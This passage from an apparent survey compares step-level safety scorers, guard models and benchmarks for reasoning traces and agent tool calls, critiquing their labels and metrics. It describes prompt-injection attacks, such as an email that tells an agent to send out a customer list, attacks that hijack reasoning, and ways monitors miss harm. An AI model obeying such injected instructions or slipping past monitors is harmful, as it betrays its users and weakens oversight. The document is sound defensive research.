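Suppose an agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent sends the list in the unsafe version but not in the two safe ones. All three versions have the same request, tools, earlier actions and hidden instruction, so a guard can tell them apart only by what the agent does next.

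*StepGuard* offers some evidence that this kind of data helps. Adding labels for intermediate prefixes raised average accuracy on three whole-trajectory tests from 80.4% to 83.8%. Adding trajectories with harmless uses of the same tools raised F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on TS-Bench-Harm, a test of single actions. Neither experiment compared matched pairs with unmatched ones, so the benefit of matching itself is unknown.

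The resulting guard still makes the mistakes that the safe examples were meant to prevent. Of its 307 false alarms on the main tests, 43.6% were for harmless uses of sensitive tools and 25.7% were for suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely.

Constructed labels are easy to produce, but many of the generated examples are unusable. In one batch of 5,250 groups, 5,048 passed automatic format and consistency checks. GLM-5.1 then scored these on six criteria, including whether the anchor was the unsafe step, and only 1,630, or 31% of the original batch, passed. GLM-5.1 had also written the trajectories and labelled the steps, so its audit could easily miss its own mistakes. A human check of 100 traces from another dataset found the finished guard correct on 82% of them, but it didn't test the training labels.

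The way the data is made also makes it less realistic. The model playing the agent sees the plan when it writes each action, so the unsafe action follows a script and may not resemble a real agent's mistake. Because every plan must have exactly one anchor, the data leaves out trajectories in which people could reasonably disagree about where the harm begins. The instructions for the safe versions tell the agent to explain the risk, so a guard could learn to treat talk of risk as a sign of safe behaviour, even though a real agent can mention a risk and go ahead anyway.

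Choi and colleagues built their training data for robot guards in a similar way, but varied both the action and the situation. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous. Moving the power strip away is safe even though the hazard is present, and watering the plant is safe once the power strip is gone. The guard therefore can't rely on the action or the hazard alone. An image generator drew the scenes, and a language model checked that each image still showed the intended hazard.

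Their results suggest how much realism can matter. Qwen-3-VL-32B, a general model not trained on this data, judged risk correctly in 71.8% of the generated test cases but only 49.7% of the real ones. The other large open models they tested also did roughly 20 points worse on real scenes. The real scenarios were written separately, so they may simply be harder, but the gap is large enough that results on generated data alone are unconvincing.

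### Labels from software tools

Of all areas of safety, computer code comes closest to having an answer key. Static analysers search code for known kinds of vulnerability without running it. *SecCodePRM* (2026) trains a PRM on step labels from static analysers and expert annotation, and the PRM then gives a security score after every few lines of code. Its training examples include real vulnerabilities and their fixes, which show which lines made the code unsafe. Each vulnerable program and its repaired version form a natural matched pair, because they are nearly identical apart from the fix, which a real programmer wrote.

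Once an analyser is set up, each extra label costs almost nothing, and the same code always gets the same label. But an analyser recognises only the patterns in its rules. It can find a database query that includes unchecked user input, but it may well miss a payment page that lets customers set their own prices, because nothing in the code looks unusual. Analysers also flag some safe code as unsafe. When labels come from fixes, unrelated lines can be mislabelled because programmers often tidy them up in the same change. Expert annotation can correct some of these mistakes, but human labels are expensive.

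Hindsight is also a problem with analysers, because they often need the complete program, while the PRM has to score unfinished code. For example, a line that reads a file name from a user is harmless if a later line checks the name, but dangerous if the program opens the file without checking the name.

*SecCodePRM* reports that its PRM is better than earlier approaches at finding vulnerabilities in complete and partial code and at guiding a model towards secure code, without making the code less functional. Most other areas of safety, however, have nothing like a static analyser. For example, no program can decide from the text alone whether an employee is entitled to a customer's address.

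### Correcting noisy labels

All these methods produce some wrong labels, and researchers have measured how much correcting them helps in mathematics. Xie and colleagues describe two kinds of error in Monte Carlo labels. A wrong step can get a good label because the model later corrects itself, and a correct step can get a bad label because the model makes a mistake later.

To deal with the first error, a language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, that continuation no longer counts as a success for the step. For solutions continued by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 68.2% of steps, or to 71.0% with a larger checking model. No other combination tested did better, so even the best set of labels disagreed with the human labels on 29% of steps.

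The second stage, noise-aware training, revises the labels that remain. The team trains a PRM and, wherever its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, replaces the label with the score. They then train again on the revised labels, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1.

| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when the PRM picks one of eight answers |
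|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After noise-aware training as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The first PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The second gave the step 42.6 and the third 35.8. The improvement in finding errors is large, but the practical gain is smaller, since a simple majority vote among the eight answers was right 75.8% of the time, almost as often as the best of these PRMs.

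Consensus filtering is stricter because it keeps an example only if two labelling methods, such as Monte Carlo sampling and an LLM judge, agree on it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Xie and colleagues class among the PRMs trained on filtered labels, reached an F1 of 73.5. But it was trained on about 1.5 million examples, compared with 128,000 for the PRMs in the table, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the filtering.

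These methods might help with safety labels. Checking for self-correction would address cases where a harmful plan is followed by a refusal, because a continuation in which the model takes back its plan would no longer count as evidence that the plan was safe. Noise-aware training is riskier. It assumes that when the PRM's prediction differs sharply from a label, the label is probably wrong. If annotators correctly mark an unusual kind of step as unsafe and the PRM gives it a 0.9 probability of being safe, the procedure replaces the correct label with 0.9. A PRM is most likely to misjudge unusual dangers, so this could remove some of the most valuable labels.

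Keeping only the examples on which two labelling methods agree works well only if the methods make different mistakes. If each method gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the examples, and only about 1.2% of those are wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, filtering removes nothing and 10% of the labels are still wrong. Two language models with similar training and the same prompt may be closer to the second case.

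Filtering out disputed steps may help a PRM learn, but it also makes a test easier than real use. *StepGuard*'s version of TS-Bench-Harm leaves out every action with a borderline label and keeps 416 that are clearly safe or unsafe. *ForeSight*, as described earlier, kept only responses on which three judges agreed.

Filtering out disputed steps can change which scorer looks best. Suppose a test has 80 clear steps and 20 disputed ones, all with adjudicated labels. Scorer A is right on 95% of the clear steps and 60% of the disputed ones, and scorer B is right on 92% and 80%. On the full test, B is more accurate, with 89.6% to A's 88%. Without the disputed steps, A is more accurate, with 95% to B's 92%, although B is the better choice for anyone who has to deal with both kinds.

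## Benchmarks built from reasoning traces

A benchmark for step scorers consists of traces with labelled steps and a rule for comparing a scorer's outputs with the labels. HarmThoughts, the most detailed one for safety, is labelled sentence by sentence, and several earlier examples come from it. Kakkar and colleagues built it to follow how a model gets from a harmful request to harmful text.

### Sixteen labels for a sentence

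The traces come from the training data of *ReasoningShield* (2025), a guard model that judges whole traces. Four open-weight models generated them: OpenThinker-7B, an 8B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B. Of the 4,358 traces, 1,565 are labelled harmful, 452 partially harmful and 2,341 safe. Kakkar and colleagues dropped the safe traces and sampled 1,018 of the others, which contain 56,931 sentences.

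Each sentence gets one of 16 labels for its role in the trace. The labels form three groups, and the harmful group has four subtypes.

| Group | Labels | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: disabling safety | overriding a refusal; recasting the request as acceptable; adding an empty disclaimer | 2.9% |
| Harmful: enabling compliance | assuming the user has a benign motive; adopting a persona | 2.1% |
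| Harmful: carrying out harm | outlining the task; supplying harmful knowledge; checking it for accuracy; working around an obstacle | 60.5% |
| Harmful: concealing harm | advising on how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Safety-preserving | acknowledging a risk; offering a safe alternative; citing a rule or law | 8.5% |
| Neutral | asking what the user intends; weighing ethics without deciding; filler | 22.6% |

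In the Wi-Fi trace from the first section, the sentence "They probably just forgot their own password, so helping is fine" would count as assuming a benign motive. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) divides traces less finely, using only four roles: question, harmful, safe and neutral. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* has 20 labels, but it allows several per sentence and mostly covers models that refuse.

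People labelled only a small part of HarmThoughts. Kakkar and colleagues gave 12 candidates a screening test and kept the eight who scored above 60%. These eight, divided into two groups, labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces. The annotators and researchers then discussed their disagreements, rewrote unclear definitions, and took the majority label as final. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the full dataset, with some of the human-labelled sentences in its prompt as examples. This cost $22.38, or about 0.04 cents a sentence.

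The labels can be used to test whether harm builds up in stages. Kakkar and colleagues found the first sentence in each trace that carries out harm and looked at the five sentences before it. In about 70% of the traces with such a sentence, none of the preceding five disabled a safeguard, made an excuse or mentioned a safety concern. A monitor looking for these warning signs would have found none in that span, which weakens the case for early interruption. Interrupting at the first harmful sentence could still stop some of these traces before much damage, because that sentence may only outline the task.

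### What the scores measure

Kakkar and colleagues tested three kinds of scorer at assigning the right label. The first kind uses the internal activations of the models that wrote the traces. For example, the difference-of-means method averages the activations for sentences with and without a label, subtracts one average from the other, and measures how strongly a new sentence's activations point in the resulting direction. A linear probe learns such a direction by training a simple classifier. The other two kinds, prompted general models and smaller models fine-tuned on the dataset, use the text itself.

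The main measure is macro F1, which calculates F1 for each label separately and then takes a simple average.

| Scorer | Macro F1 on 16 labels |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines (a non-linear activation method) | 0.25–0.38 |
| Difference of means | 0.30–0.42 |
| Linear probes | 0.46–0.50 |
| GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemini models, prompted | 0.33–0.56 |
| BERT and RoBERTa (older, small language models), fine-tuned | 0.48–0.50 |
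| Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, fine-tuned | 0.62 and 0.64 |

The activation methods did much better when the only choice was between harmful and safe. Linear probes scored above 0.85, and the other two methods scored 0.70 to 0.80. Kakkar and colleagues conclude that coarse tests can make monitors look more capable than they are.

Part of this fall comes from how the score is calculated. Merging labels can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but never the reverse. If a probe confuses outlining a crime with supplying knowledge for it, that is an error with 16 labels but not with two. Macro F1 also gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, and only 296 sentences override a refusal, while 22,310 supply harmful knowledge. A program that always chose the most common label would score about 0.41 on two labels and 0.04 on 16, so a probe's 0.50 on 16 labels is well above chance.

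How much the fine-grained labels matter depends on the scorer's job. A guard that only has to stop a model can still do its job if it confuses two ways of carrying out harm, but not if it confuses an empty disclaimer with a real warning. An average over 16 labels doesn't show how often it makes the second mistake.

Kakkar and colleagues also report how often each method ranks the right label in its top five. Linear probes do so for 97% or more of sentences. The baseline for this measure is high, because a program that ignored the text could score 80% by always listing the five most common labels in the dataset.

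All these scorers judged each sentence on its own, although Claude had the whole trace when it assigned the labels. Some of the scorers' errors therefore come from missing context, and Kakkar and colleagues expect scorers that also receive the earlier sentences to do better.

The benchmark contains no benign traces, so it doesn't measure false alarms on them. Its 17,702 harmless sentences all come from traces that someone had already judged at least partly harmful. Benign traces could produce many more false alarms, for example when a chemistry student asks about explosives or when a careful refusal describes the danger.

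The high share of harmful sentences, 69%, also inflates a scorer's precision. A monitor that caught 85% of harmful sentences and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest would be right in about 93% of its flags here, but in only about 5% if harmful sentences made up 1% of the total. Even the 5% figure assumes that the monitor wrongly flags sentences in benign traces no more often than harmless sentences in harmful traces. The missing 2,341 safe traces were the obvious data for testing that assumption.

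### Whose labels the fine-tuned model learned

The fine-tuned 3B model scored 0.64, against 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system without fine-tuning. The lead may be real, but the comparison is doubtful because the two systems seem to have been tested on different sets of sentences. Kakkar and colleagues describe the test set as the same for both, yet Gemini's score covers 54,208 sentences, nearly the whole dataset, while a fair test of the 3B model can use only sentences held back from its training.

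The more serious problem is that Claude wrote nearly all the labels for both training and testing, so fine-tuning may teach a model Claude's labelling habits rather than how to recognise harmful reasoning. Suppose Claude's labels match careful human judgement for 80% of sentences. A model that copied Claude perfectly would score 100% on the benchmark but be right only 80% of the time. A prompted judge that was right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to Claude's, would match the labels on at most 71% of sentences, so the benchmark would rank it below the less accurate model.

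Some labels appear not to follow the scheme's own rules. Under those rules, a warning followed by harmful help is an empty disclaimer. But in one published example, the sentence "Creating a fake passport is a serious offense" is labelled as acknowledging a risk, even though the model immediately explains how to forge one. In another, a sentence that credits the user with educational motives is labelled as an excuse for complying, even though the model refuses in the next sentence.

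The totals suggest the same problem. The dataset has 2,919 sentences that acknowledge a risk and only 678 empty disclaimers, although 1,006 of the 1,018 traces go on to carry out harm. Some of the acknowledgements may come after the harmful part or before a brief refusal, but that seems unlikely to explain a ratio of more than four to one. Acknowledging a risk counts as safety-preserving and an empty disclaimer as harmful, so such errors would also affect the simpler two-label test.

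### Why matching proportions don't show agreement

Kakkar and colleagues checked Claude's labelling by comparing how often each label occurs in the human-labelled sample and in the full dataset. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 bits (identical) to 1 bit (no overlap), was 0.035 bits. They describe this as strong annotation consistency, but two labellers can have the same label frequencies and still disagree about every sentence.

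Suppose Anna and Ben read the same 100 sentences. Anna marks the first 50 as harmful, and Ben marks the last 50.

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: harmful | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Anna: harmless | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both mark 50% of the sentences as harmful, so the divergence is 0, even though they disagree on every sentence. These totals would be the same if they had marked the same 50 sentences. The divergence depends only on the totals, so it doesn't measure agreement, which depends on the cells inside the table.

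The same can happen with 16 labels. If a program ignored the text and assigned labels at random in the same proportions as HarmThoughts, the divergence between its label distribution and the dataset's would be close to 0, but it would match the dataset's label for only about 21% of sentences.

The check is even weaker here because the two sets of proportions mostly describe different sentences. The 691 human-labelled sentences come from only 13 traces, so their mix of labels might be unusual, and a close match could hide errors in Claude's labels. A better check would be to have Claude label those sentences, except any used as examples in its prompt, and count how often it agreed with the human majority. That would cost less than 30 cents at the published price.

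Kakkar and colleagues cite the models' activations as independent support for the labels. Several pairs of labels that sound alike or occur close together, such as overriding a refusal and acknowledging a risk, correspond to clearly different directions in the activations. This is evidence that the labels track some real difference between sentences, though the difference may just be in wording. A labeller who consistently misapplied a rule could produce equally clear directions.

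### A process reward model trained on safety labels

HarmThoughts tests probes, prompted models and small classifiers, but no PRM. *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a PRM specifically for safety, but it covers a different kind of danger, in which ordinary advice becomes unsafe because of the situation. Advice to reply to a text message, for instance, is harmless unless the person is driving.

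The SituationAfford dataset begins with 2,550 written scenes and 7,506 requests about them. A language model answered almost every request twice, using up to seven steps per answer. This produced 15,011 reasoning trajectories with about 104,000 steps in total. The paper's list of contributions mistakenly gives 15,011 as the number of steps. GPT-4o gave each step two labels, one for whether it follows logically from the earlier steps and one for whether it relies on an unsafe action.

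GPT-4o labelled each step using only the scene, the request and the steps so far, so its labels avoid the hindsight problem in HarmThoughts. A second model-based check removed trajectories with at least two wrong labels, but no person checked the step labels. The 33 human annotators judged a sample of 150 for whether requests were harmful and whether complete responses were safe and helpful.

The human verdicts seem to conflict with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o marked 45% of all steps as unsafe, or about three in every seven-step trajectory, while the most common human verdict on whole responses was "safe and helpful". Both could be correct if the unsafe steps are concentrated in the responses that humans did not judge safe and helpful. GPT-4o may also have applied a stricter standard than the humans did, and only human labels for individual steps could settle this.

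The PRM, AffordRanker, was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps, it reached an F1 of 0.82 for safety. Beaver-7B-v3.0-cost, a model trained on human preferences about safe responses, scored 0.65, and four PRMs built to judge reasoning scored between 0.32 and 0.37.

These baselines are weak. The reasoning PRMs were not trained on safety, and Beaver was not trained on this dataset. If F1 here is for unsafe steps, flagging every step would score 0.67 on the balanced set, slightly more than Beaver. AffordRanker was also trained and tested on GPT-4o's labels, so its score of 0.82 may partly reflect how well it imitates GPT-4o.

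The PRM's F1 was 0.94 on the first step and 0.93 on the last, but about 0.73 to 0.76 on steps two to four. Adak and colleagues suggest that the middle steps are harder because the situation is still developing. Unsafe steps may also be more common at some positions, which would change F1 even if the PRM's skill stayed the same. The PRM made errors in over 28% of cases involving physical injury, compared with under 12% of general ones. For example, it accepted a step about hiking along an exposed ridge in a thunderstorm.

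Adak and colleagues then used AffordRanker to choose among sampled responses. A judge model decided whether each chosen response was at least as safe as the dataset's own trajectories. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share that passed rose from 28% to 34% with the PRM alone. When the model also criticised its own first attempts before writing new ones, the share reached 52% with two samples and 71% with eight. Much of the gain seems to depend on self-criticism, but the rise from two samples to eight suggests that the PRM's ranking contributes too. Human annotators preferred the guided response in 81 of 100 pairs.

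The published selection rule picks the trajectory with the highest total, but a label of 1 means a violation, so the rule would pick the worst trajectory. Since the chosen responses were safer, the program presumably reverses the scores.

### A monitor for faulty or hijacked reasoning

Wang and colleagues had people label individual steps for faulty reasoning rather than harmful content. They also count a trace as unsafe if it wastes computation.

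The benchmark contains 4,111 reasoning traces. A thousand contain ordinary mathematical reasoning from ProcessBench, and the rest come from four attacks. One attack puts corrupted examples in the prompt, another plants a wrong answer, a third adds misleading background text, and the last traps the model in a loop. Annotators marked each faulty step and assigned it one of nine error types, such as a missing constraint, a logical fallacy or a premature conclusion.

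The attacks produced different kinds of errors. About 61% of the errors from corrupted examples were departures from the original goal, and about 70% of the errors from the loop attack were loops. Loops were almost absent from the ordinary mathematical traces, so a loop is fairly good evidence of an attack.

The monitor is a general language model with the nine error types in its prompt. It reads each new step along with the problem and all earlier steps, and it can interrupt the model it monitors. The prompt excludes guesses and questions from the errors, since exploring a wrong idea is a normal part of reasoning.

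| Scorer | First faulty step located correctly |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (a detector of factual errors) | 44.36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.83% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 73.11% |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 82.66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, prompted | 84.00% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, prompted | 84.88% |

The result is good evidence that a prompted model can locate many kinds of reasoning error. It is weaker evidence about PRMs, because the only one tested was trained on mathematics, not on errors such as loops and hijacked goals. A PRM trained on the nine error types might do much better. None of these numbers measures whether a scorer would notice harmful content.

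The measure also counts only traces that contain an error, so a monitor that often interrupted sound reasoning could still score well. ProcessBench avoids this problem by also requiring a scorer to do well on sound solutions. Wang and colleagues leave false alarms to future work.

The published numbers are not fully consistent. Wang and colleagues report testing on 450 traces, but describe the set as 50 from each of five sources, which would make 250. The prompted models' percentages all fit a total of 450, but the PRM's doesn't, since 309 correct answers would be 68.67% and 310 would be 68.89%. Wang and colleagues may have tested the PRM on different traces, or its figure may be an average calculated in another way. Such a difference probably doesn't explain the 16-point gap, but the gap's exact size is uncertain.

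### Labels for whole traces

Other benchmarks give each trace a single label or score it on several scales. This takes less annotation work and makes benign cases easier to include. *SafeChain*, an earlier study of 13 reasoning models, judged traces and final answers separately and gave each trace one safety label.

*ReasoningShield* adds a middle category for partially harmful traces and a written analysis of each trace. The analysis may mention the dangerous passage, but it doesn't label steps in a form that a program could compare with a scorer's output. *ReasoningShield* also offers fairly direct evidence that training on traces helps. Its 1B and 3B guards reached average F1 scores of 87.5 and 89.6 on traces, compared with 78.7 and 80.0 for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Each pair uses the same base model and a similar training method.

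The 1B guard improved most, from 73.6 to 91.2, on traces answering requests from AIR-Bench, which also supplied requests for the training data. Training on requests from the same source may explain some of that gain. It is unlikely to explain all of the guard's improvement, because the guard also gained more than six points on requests from BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, which aren't among the training sources that Kakkar and colleagues list.

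*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines whole-trace labels with quotations that support them. The team gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 43% of them safe, to four reasoning models, two of which had been edited to suppress refusals. After removing incomplete outputs, they kept 5,000 combinations of prompt, trace and answer. TRACE is a much better test of false alarms than HarmThoughts because 54% of its traces are safe.

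Three language models labelled each prompt, trace and answer, and the majority label was used. Each model also had to quote the passage behind its verdict. A person reviewed an item only if no model on the majority side had supplied an exact quotation. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't send the hardest cases to people. For example, if two models call a trace safe and the third calls it unsafe, the majority label stands without human review as long as one of the two quotes a sentence exactly.

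Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models. Average F1 was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on reasoning traces, so traces were the hardest to judge. The best guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.3 on traces, missing 13.7% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 15.8% of the safe ones. Flagging every trace as unsafe would give an F1 of about 63, and six of the guards scored lower.

The quotations make it possible to test whether a guard locates the harmful passage. Wu and colleagues measured the word overlap between a guard's explanation and the quoted evidence, and the best score on traces was only 14.9%. This is weak evidence that guards can't locate harm, because added explanation and paraphrasing also lower the score. A guard that quotes a ten-word passage exactly and adds 50 words of explanation that don't repeat it scores 2 × 10 / (60 + 10), or 29%. A guard that paraphrases the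 passage accurately could score close to zero.

*SafeRBench* tests the models that write the traces instead of the scorers that judge them. It puts 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models and scores the results on ten dimensions. Some are simple, such as the share of a trace's words that belong to directly harmful passages. Others are harder to interpret. "Trajectory coherence" compares the risk in the trace with the risk in the answer:

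R = Σ (t/T) sₜ, coherence = 1 − |σ(R) − σ(L − 1.5)|

Here sₜ is the risk score of passage t, T is the number of passages, L is the answer's risk level from 0 to 3, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Later passages count more, but R is a sum, so it grows with the length of the trace. If every passage is harmful (sₜ = 1) and the answer has the highest risk level, a two-passage trace scores 1.00 and a ten-passage trace scores 0.82, although both traces match their answers equally well.

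A mean can hide a serious problem, as with the step scores in the Wi-Fi example. *Chain of Risk* reports both the mean and the maximum of its 20 severity scores. If one score is 5 and the other 19 are 1, the mean is only 1.2, but the maximum is 5.

The last column of the table below lists what each benchmark tested, which in the case of SafeRBench is not a set of scorers.

| Benchmark | Unit | Label scheme | Label source | Benign cases | Systems tested |
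|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmThoughts (Kakkar and colleagues) | Sentence | 16 roles in three groups | Claude Sonnet 4.6; people for 691 sentences | Harmless sentences, but no benign traces | Activation methods, prompted models, fine-tuned classifiers |
| SituationAfford (Adak and colleagues) | Step, up to seven per trajectory | Two yes-or-no labels, for logic and safety | GPT-4o, with a model-based check | Safe steps, but requests chosen to be harmful | A safety PRM, four reasoning PRMs, two safety cost models |
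| Reasoning safety monitor (Wang and colleagues) | Passage between blank lines | First faulty step and nine error types | People | Accuracy covers only faulty traces | Four prompted models, one mathematical PRM, one factual-error detector |
| *ReasoningShield* | Whole trace | Safe, partially harmful or harmful, with written analysis | People, for the test set | Safe traces | Guard models |
| TRACE (Wu and colleagues) | Whole trace, with quoted evidence | Safe or unsafe | Vote of three models; people where quotations fail | 54% of traces | 18 guard models |
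| *SafeRBench* | Passage, trace and answer | Six intent labels and ten dimensions | Mainly GPT-4o, with human checks | None; all requests are harmful | 19 reasoning models |

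## Benchmarks built from agents' actions

In benchmarks for agents, a scorer judges whether a proposed tool call is safe before it runs, based on the user's request, the history and usually a description of the available tools.

A scorer often can't judge whether a tool call is safe from the call alone. Emailing invoices to an outside address is fine if the user asked for it, but not if the instruction came from an email that the user only wanted summarised. The scorer therefore has to identify the source of the instruction.

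### TS-Bench

Mou and colleagues released TS-Bench, a benchmark for this task, in January 2026. It has 7,188 test steps and 2,193 training steps from agents run on tasks from four existing datasets. The danger comes from users' harmful requests in AgentHarm and AgentAlign, and from injected instructions in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Each step is labelled safe, borderline or unsafe.

| Source | Use | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe | Total |
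|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Test | 206 | 315 | 210 | 731 |
| Agent Security Bench, seven domains | Test | 2,700 | 1,466 | 1,071 | 5,237 |
| AgentDojo | Test | 868 | none | 352 | 1,220 |
| AgentAlign | Training | 123 | 237 | 313 | 673 |
| Agent Security Bench, three other domains | Training | 720 | 469 | 331 | 1,520 |

Most of the labels follow from a rule, and each source has its own:

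- AgentHarm: experts identified the harmful tools. For a malicious request, a call to one of these tools is unsafe and every other call is borderline. All calls for benign requests are safe.
- Agent Security Bench: the label depends on the tool. Aggressive attack tools are unsafe, milder attack tools are borderline and normal tools are safe.
- AgentDojo: a call that serves the user's task is safe. A call that serves an injected task is unsafe if it changes something. If it changes nothing, Mou and colleagues drop it as ambiguous.
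- AgentAlign: three language models voted on the steps of malicious tasks, and a human check agreed with about 90% of the labels.

These rules allow shortcuts. In Agent Security Bench, a scorer with a list of the attack tools could separate safe steps from all the others without using the request or the history. In AgentHarm, if borderline counts as unsafe, the label depends only on the request, so a scorer would not need the proposed call. AgentDojo tests the judgement of actions better than either, because its attacks use ordinary tools such as email.

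Mou and colleagues also trained a guard model, TS-Guard, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then gives three verdicts: whether the request is malicious, whether an attack caused the proposed call, and how harmful the call is (0, 0.5 or 1). During reinforcement learning, each wrong verdict reduced the reward by a third of its maximum.

With borderline cases counted as unsafe, training raised TS-Guard's F1 from 80.2 to 90.2 on AgentHarm, from 63.0 to 94.8 on Agent Security Bench and from 50.5 to 86.2 on AgentDojo. The gain on Agent Security Bench is the least surprising, because the training data included other domains of the same dataset. Mou and colleagues checked that no test item was worded much like a training item, but this doesn't rule out that TS-Guard learned the dataset's labelling rule. TS-Guard never trained on AgentDojo,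 so its gain there is better evidence that it learned something general.

High F1 scores on AgentHarm are easy to reach because 72% of the steps are unsafe when borderline steps count as unsafe. Flagging every step would give an F1 of 83.6, and GPT-4o scored 84.8. Its accuracy and recall imply that it flagged 161 of the 206 safe steps, while TS-Guard flagged 95, or 46%. Llama Guard 3, which was built to screen text, flagged only 37 of the safe steps and still reached an F1 of 86.4, probably because the danger in AgentHarm is visible in the user's request. On AgentDojo, where the danger isn't visible in the request, Llama Guard 3 scored 33.3.

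### What the borderline label does to the scores

Mou and colleagues scored each system in two ways. Strict scoring counts "borderline" as unsafe, and loose scoring counts it as safe. Both rules apply to the systems' verdicts as well as the labels, because TS-Guard and the prompted general models can also answer "borderline".

| Test set | Scoring | TS-Guard F1 | GPT-4o F1 | F1 from flagging every step |
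|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Strict | 90.2 | 84.8 | 83.6 |
| AgentHarm | Loose | 55.9 | 63.9 | 44.6 |
| Agent Security Bench | Strict | 94.8 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| Agent Security Bench | Loose | 77.4 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| AgentDojo | Strict | 86.2 | 56.6 | 44.8 |
| AgentDojo | Loose | 68.3 | 79.1 | 44.8 |

On AgentHarm, which system is ahead depends on how the 315 borderline steps are counted. TS-Guard leads by about 5 points when they count as unsafe and trails by 8 when they count as safe. It gave its highest harm rating to 210 steps that weren't labelled unsafe, at least 115 of them borderline, while GPT-4o gave its highest rating to 73 such steps. Whether these ratings were mistakes depends on the policy. In the earlier fake-video example, blocking the call that makes the video is correct under strict scoring and wrong under loose scoring, and many developers would want it blocked.

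The AgentDojo results are odder. No step there has a borderline label, so both kinds of scoring use the same labels and give the same results for guards that answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Yet TS-Guard's score falls by 18 points and GPT-4o's rises by more than 22. How their borderline verdicts were split between safe and unsafe steps can be worked out from the published accuracy and recall figures.

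| Verdict on AgentDojo steps | TS-Guard: safe steps | TS-Guard: unsafe steps | GPT-4o: safe steps | GPT-4o: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 804 | 37 | 328 | 0 |
| Borderline | 57 | 129 | 359 | 3 |
| Unsafe | 7 | 186 | 181 | 349 |

The step was unsafe in 129 of the 186 cases where TS-Guard answered "borderline", but safe in 359 of the 362 where GPT-4o did. Strict scoring, which counts borderline verdicts as unsafe, therefore suits TS-Guard, while loose scoring, which counts them as safe, suits GPT-4o. If each model is scored in the way that suits it, TS-Guard leads by 7 points instead of 30. Loose scoring also makes GPT-4o look much less prone to false alarms than it did in the first section. Its false positive rate falls from 62% to 21%, because 359 of its 540 false alarms were borderline verdicts.

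TS-Guard's borderline verdicts may come from its training data. In Agent Security Bench, a call that carries out an injected instruction with a mild tool counts as borderline, even if it retrieves a named patient's psychological records, which many people would consider a serious breach. In AgentDojo, a call that carries out an injected instruction with an ordinary tool counts as unsafe if it changes anything. A guard that learned the first rule would rate too many calls borderline under the second. The training reward may have added to the problem, because it penalized rating an unsafe call borderline as much as rating it safe.

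*StepGuard*, which leaves out the 315 borderline AgentHarm steps, tries both conversions of three-way verdicts and reports the better result for each guard. This is fairer to guards that use the middle verdict in unusual ways, though choosing the conversion on the test data gives them a slight advantage. General models instead receive a prompt that allows only "safe" or "unsafe". With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged 83.0% of the AgentDojo steps correctly. Mou and colleagues had measured 44.0% for the same model under strict scoring and 74.7% under loose scoring, so most of the gap between 44.0% and 83.0% comes from the middle verdict.

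*StepGuard* also tests newer models. On the AgentDojo steps, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 90.3 and Qwen3.5-397B reached 91.3, both without special training, against 83.5 for TS-Guard. On the remaining 416 AgentHarm steps, GPT-5.4 scored only 76.4. It caught all 210 unsafe steps but also flagged 130 of the 206 safe ones. GPT-4o and TS-Guard had also flagged many of these safe steps, so the labels may be partly wrong. The labelling rule marks every call for a benign request as safe, whatever the call does.

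Mou and colleagues also report exact scoring, in which a verdict is correct only if it matches the step's label out of the three possible. TS-Guard's exact accuracy was 86.6% on Agent Security Bench and 81.2% on AgentDojo, compared with 54.9% and 55.5% for GPT-4o. For AgentHarm, they report an exact accuracy of 79.9% and a loose accuracy of 64.8% for TS-Guard. These can't both be right, because a verdict that matches the label exactly is also correct under loose scoring. The error is probably in the exact figure, since 79.93% doesn't correspond to any whole number of steps out of 731, while the loose figure corresponds to 474. TS-Guard therefore probably did score below GPT-4o on AgentHarm under loose scoring.

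### From verdicts to guarded agents

A guard's effect also depends on what happens after it flags a call. Mou and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo with TS-Guard in two frameworks. LlamaFirewall stops the agent when it detects a problem. TS-Flow, their own framework, gives the guard's analysis to the agent and lets it choose another action.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
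|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard in LlamaFirewall | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard in TS-Flow | 1.2% | 42.8% |

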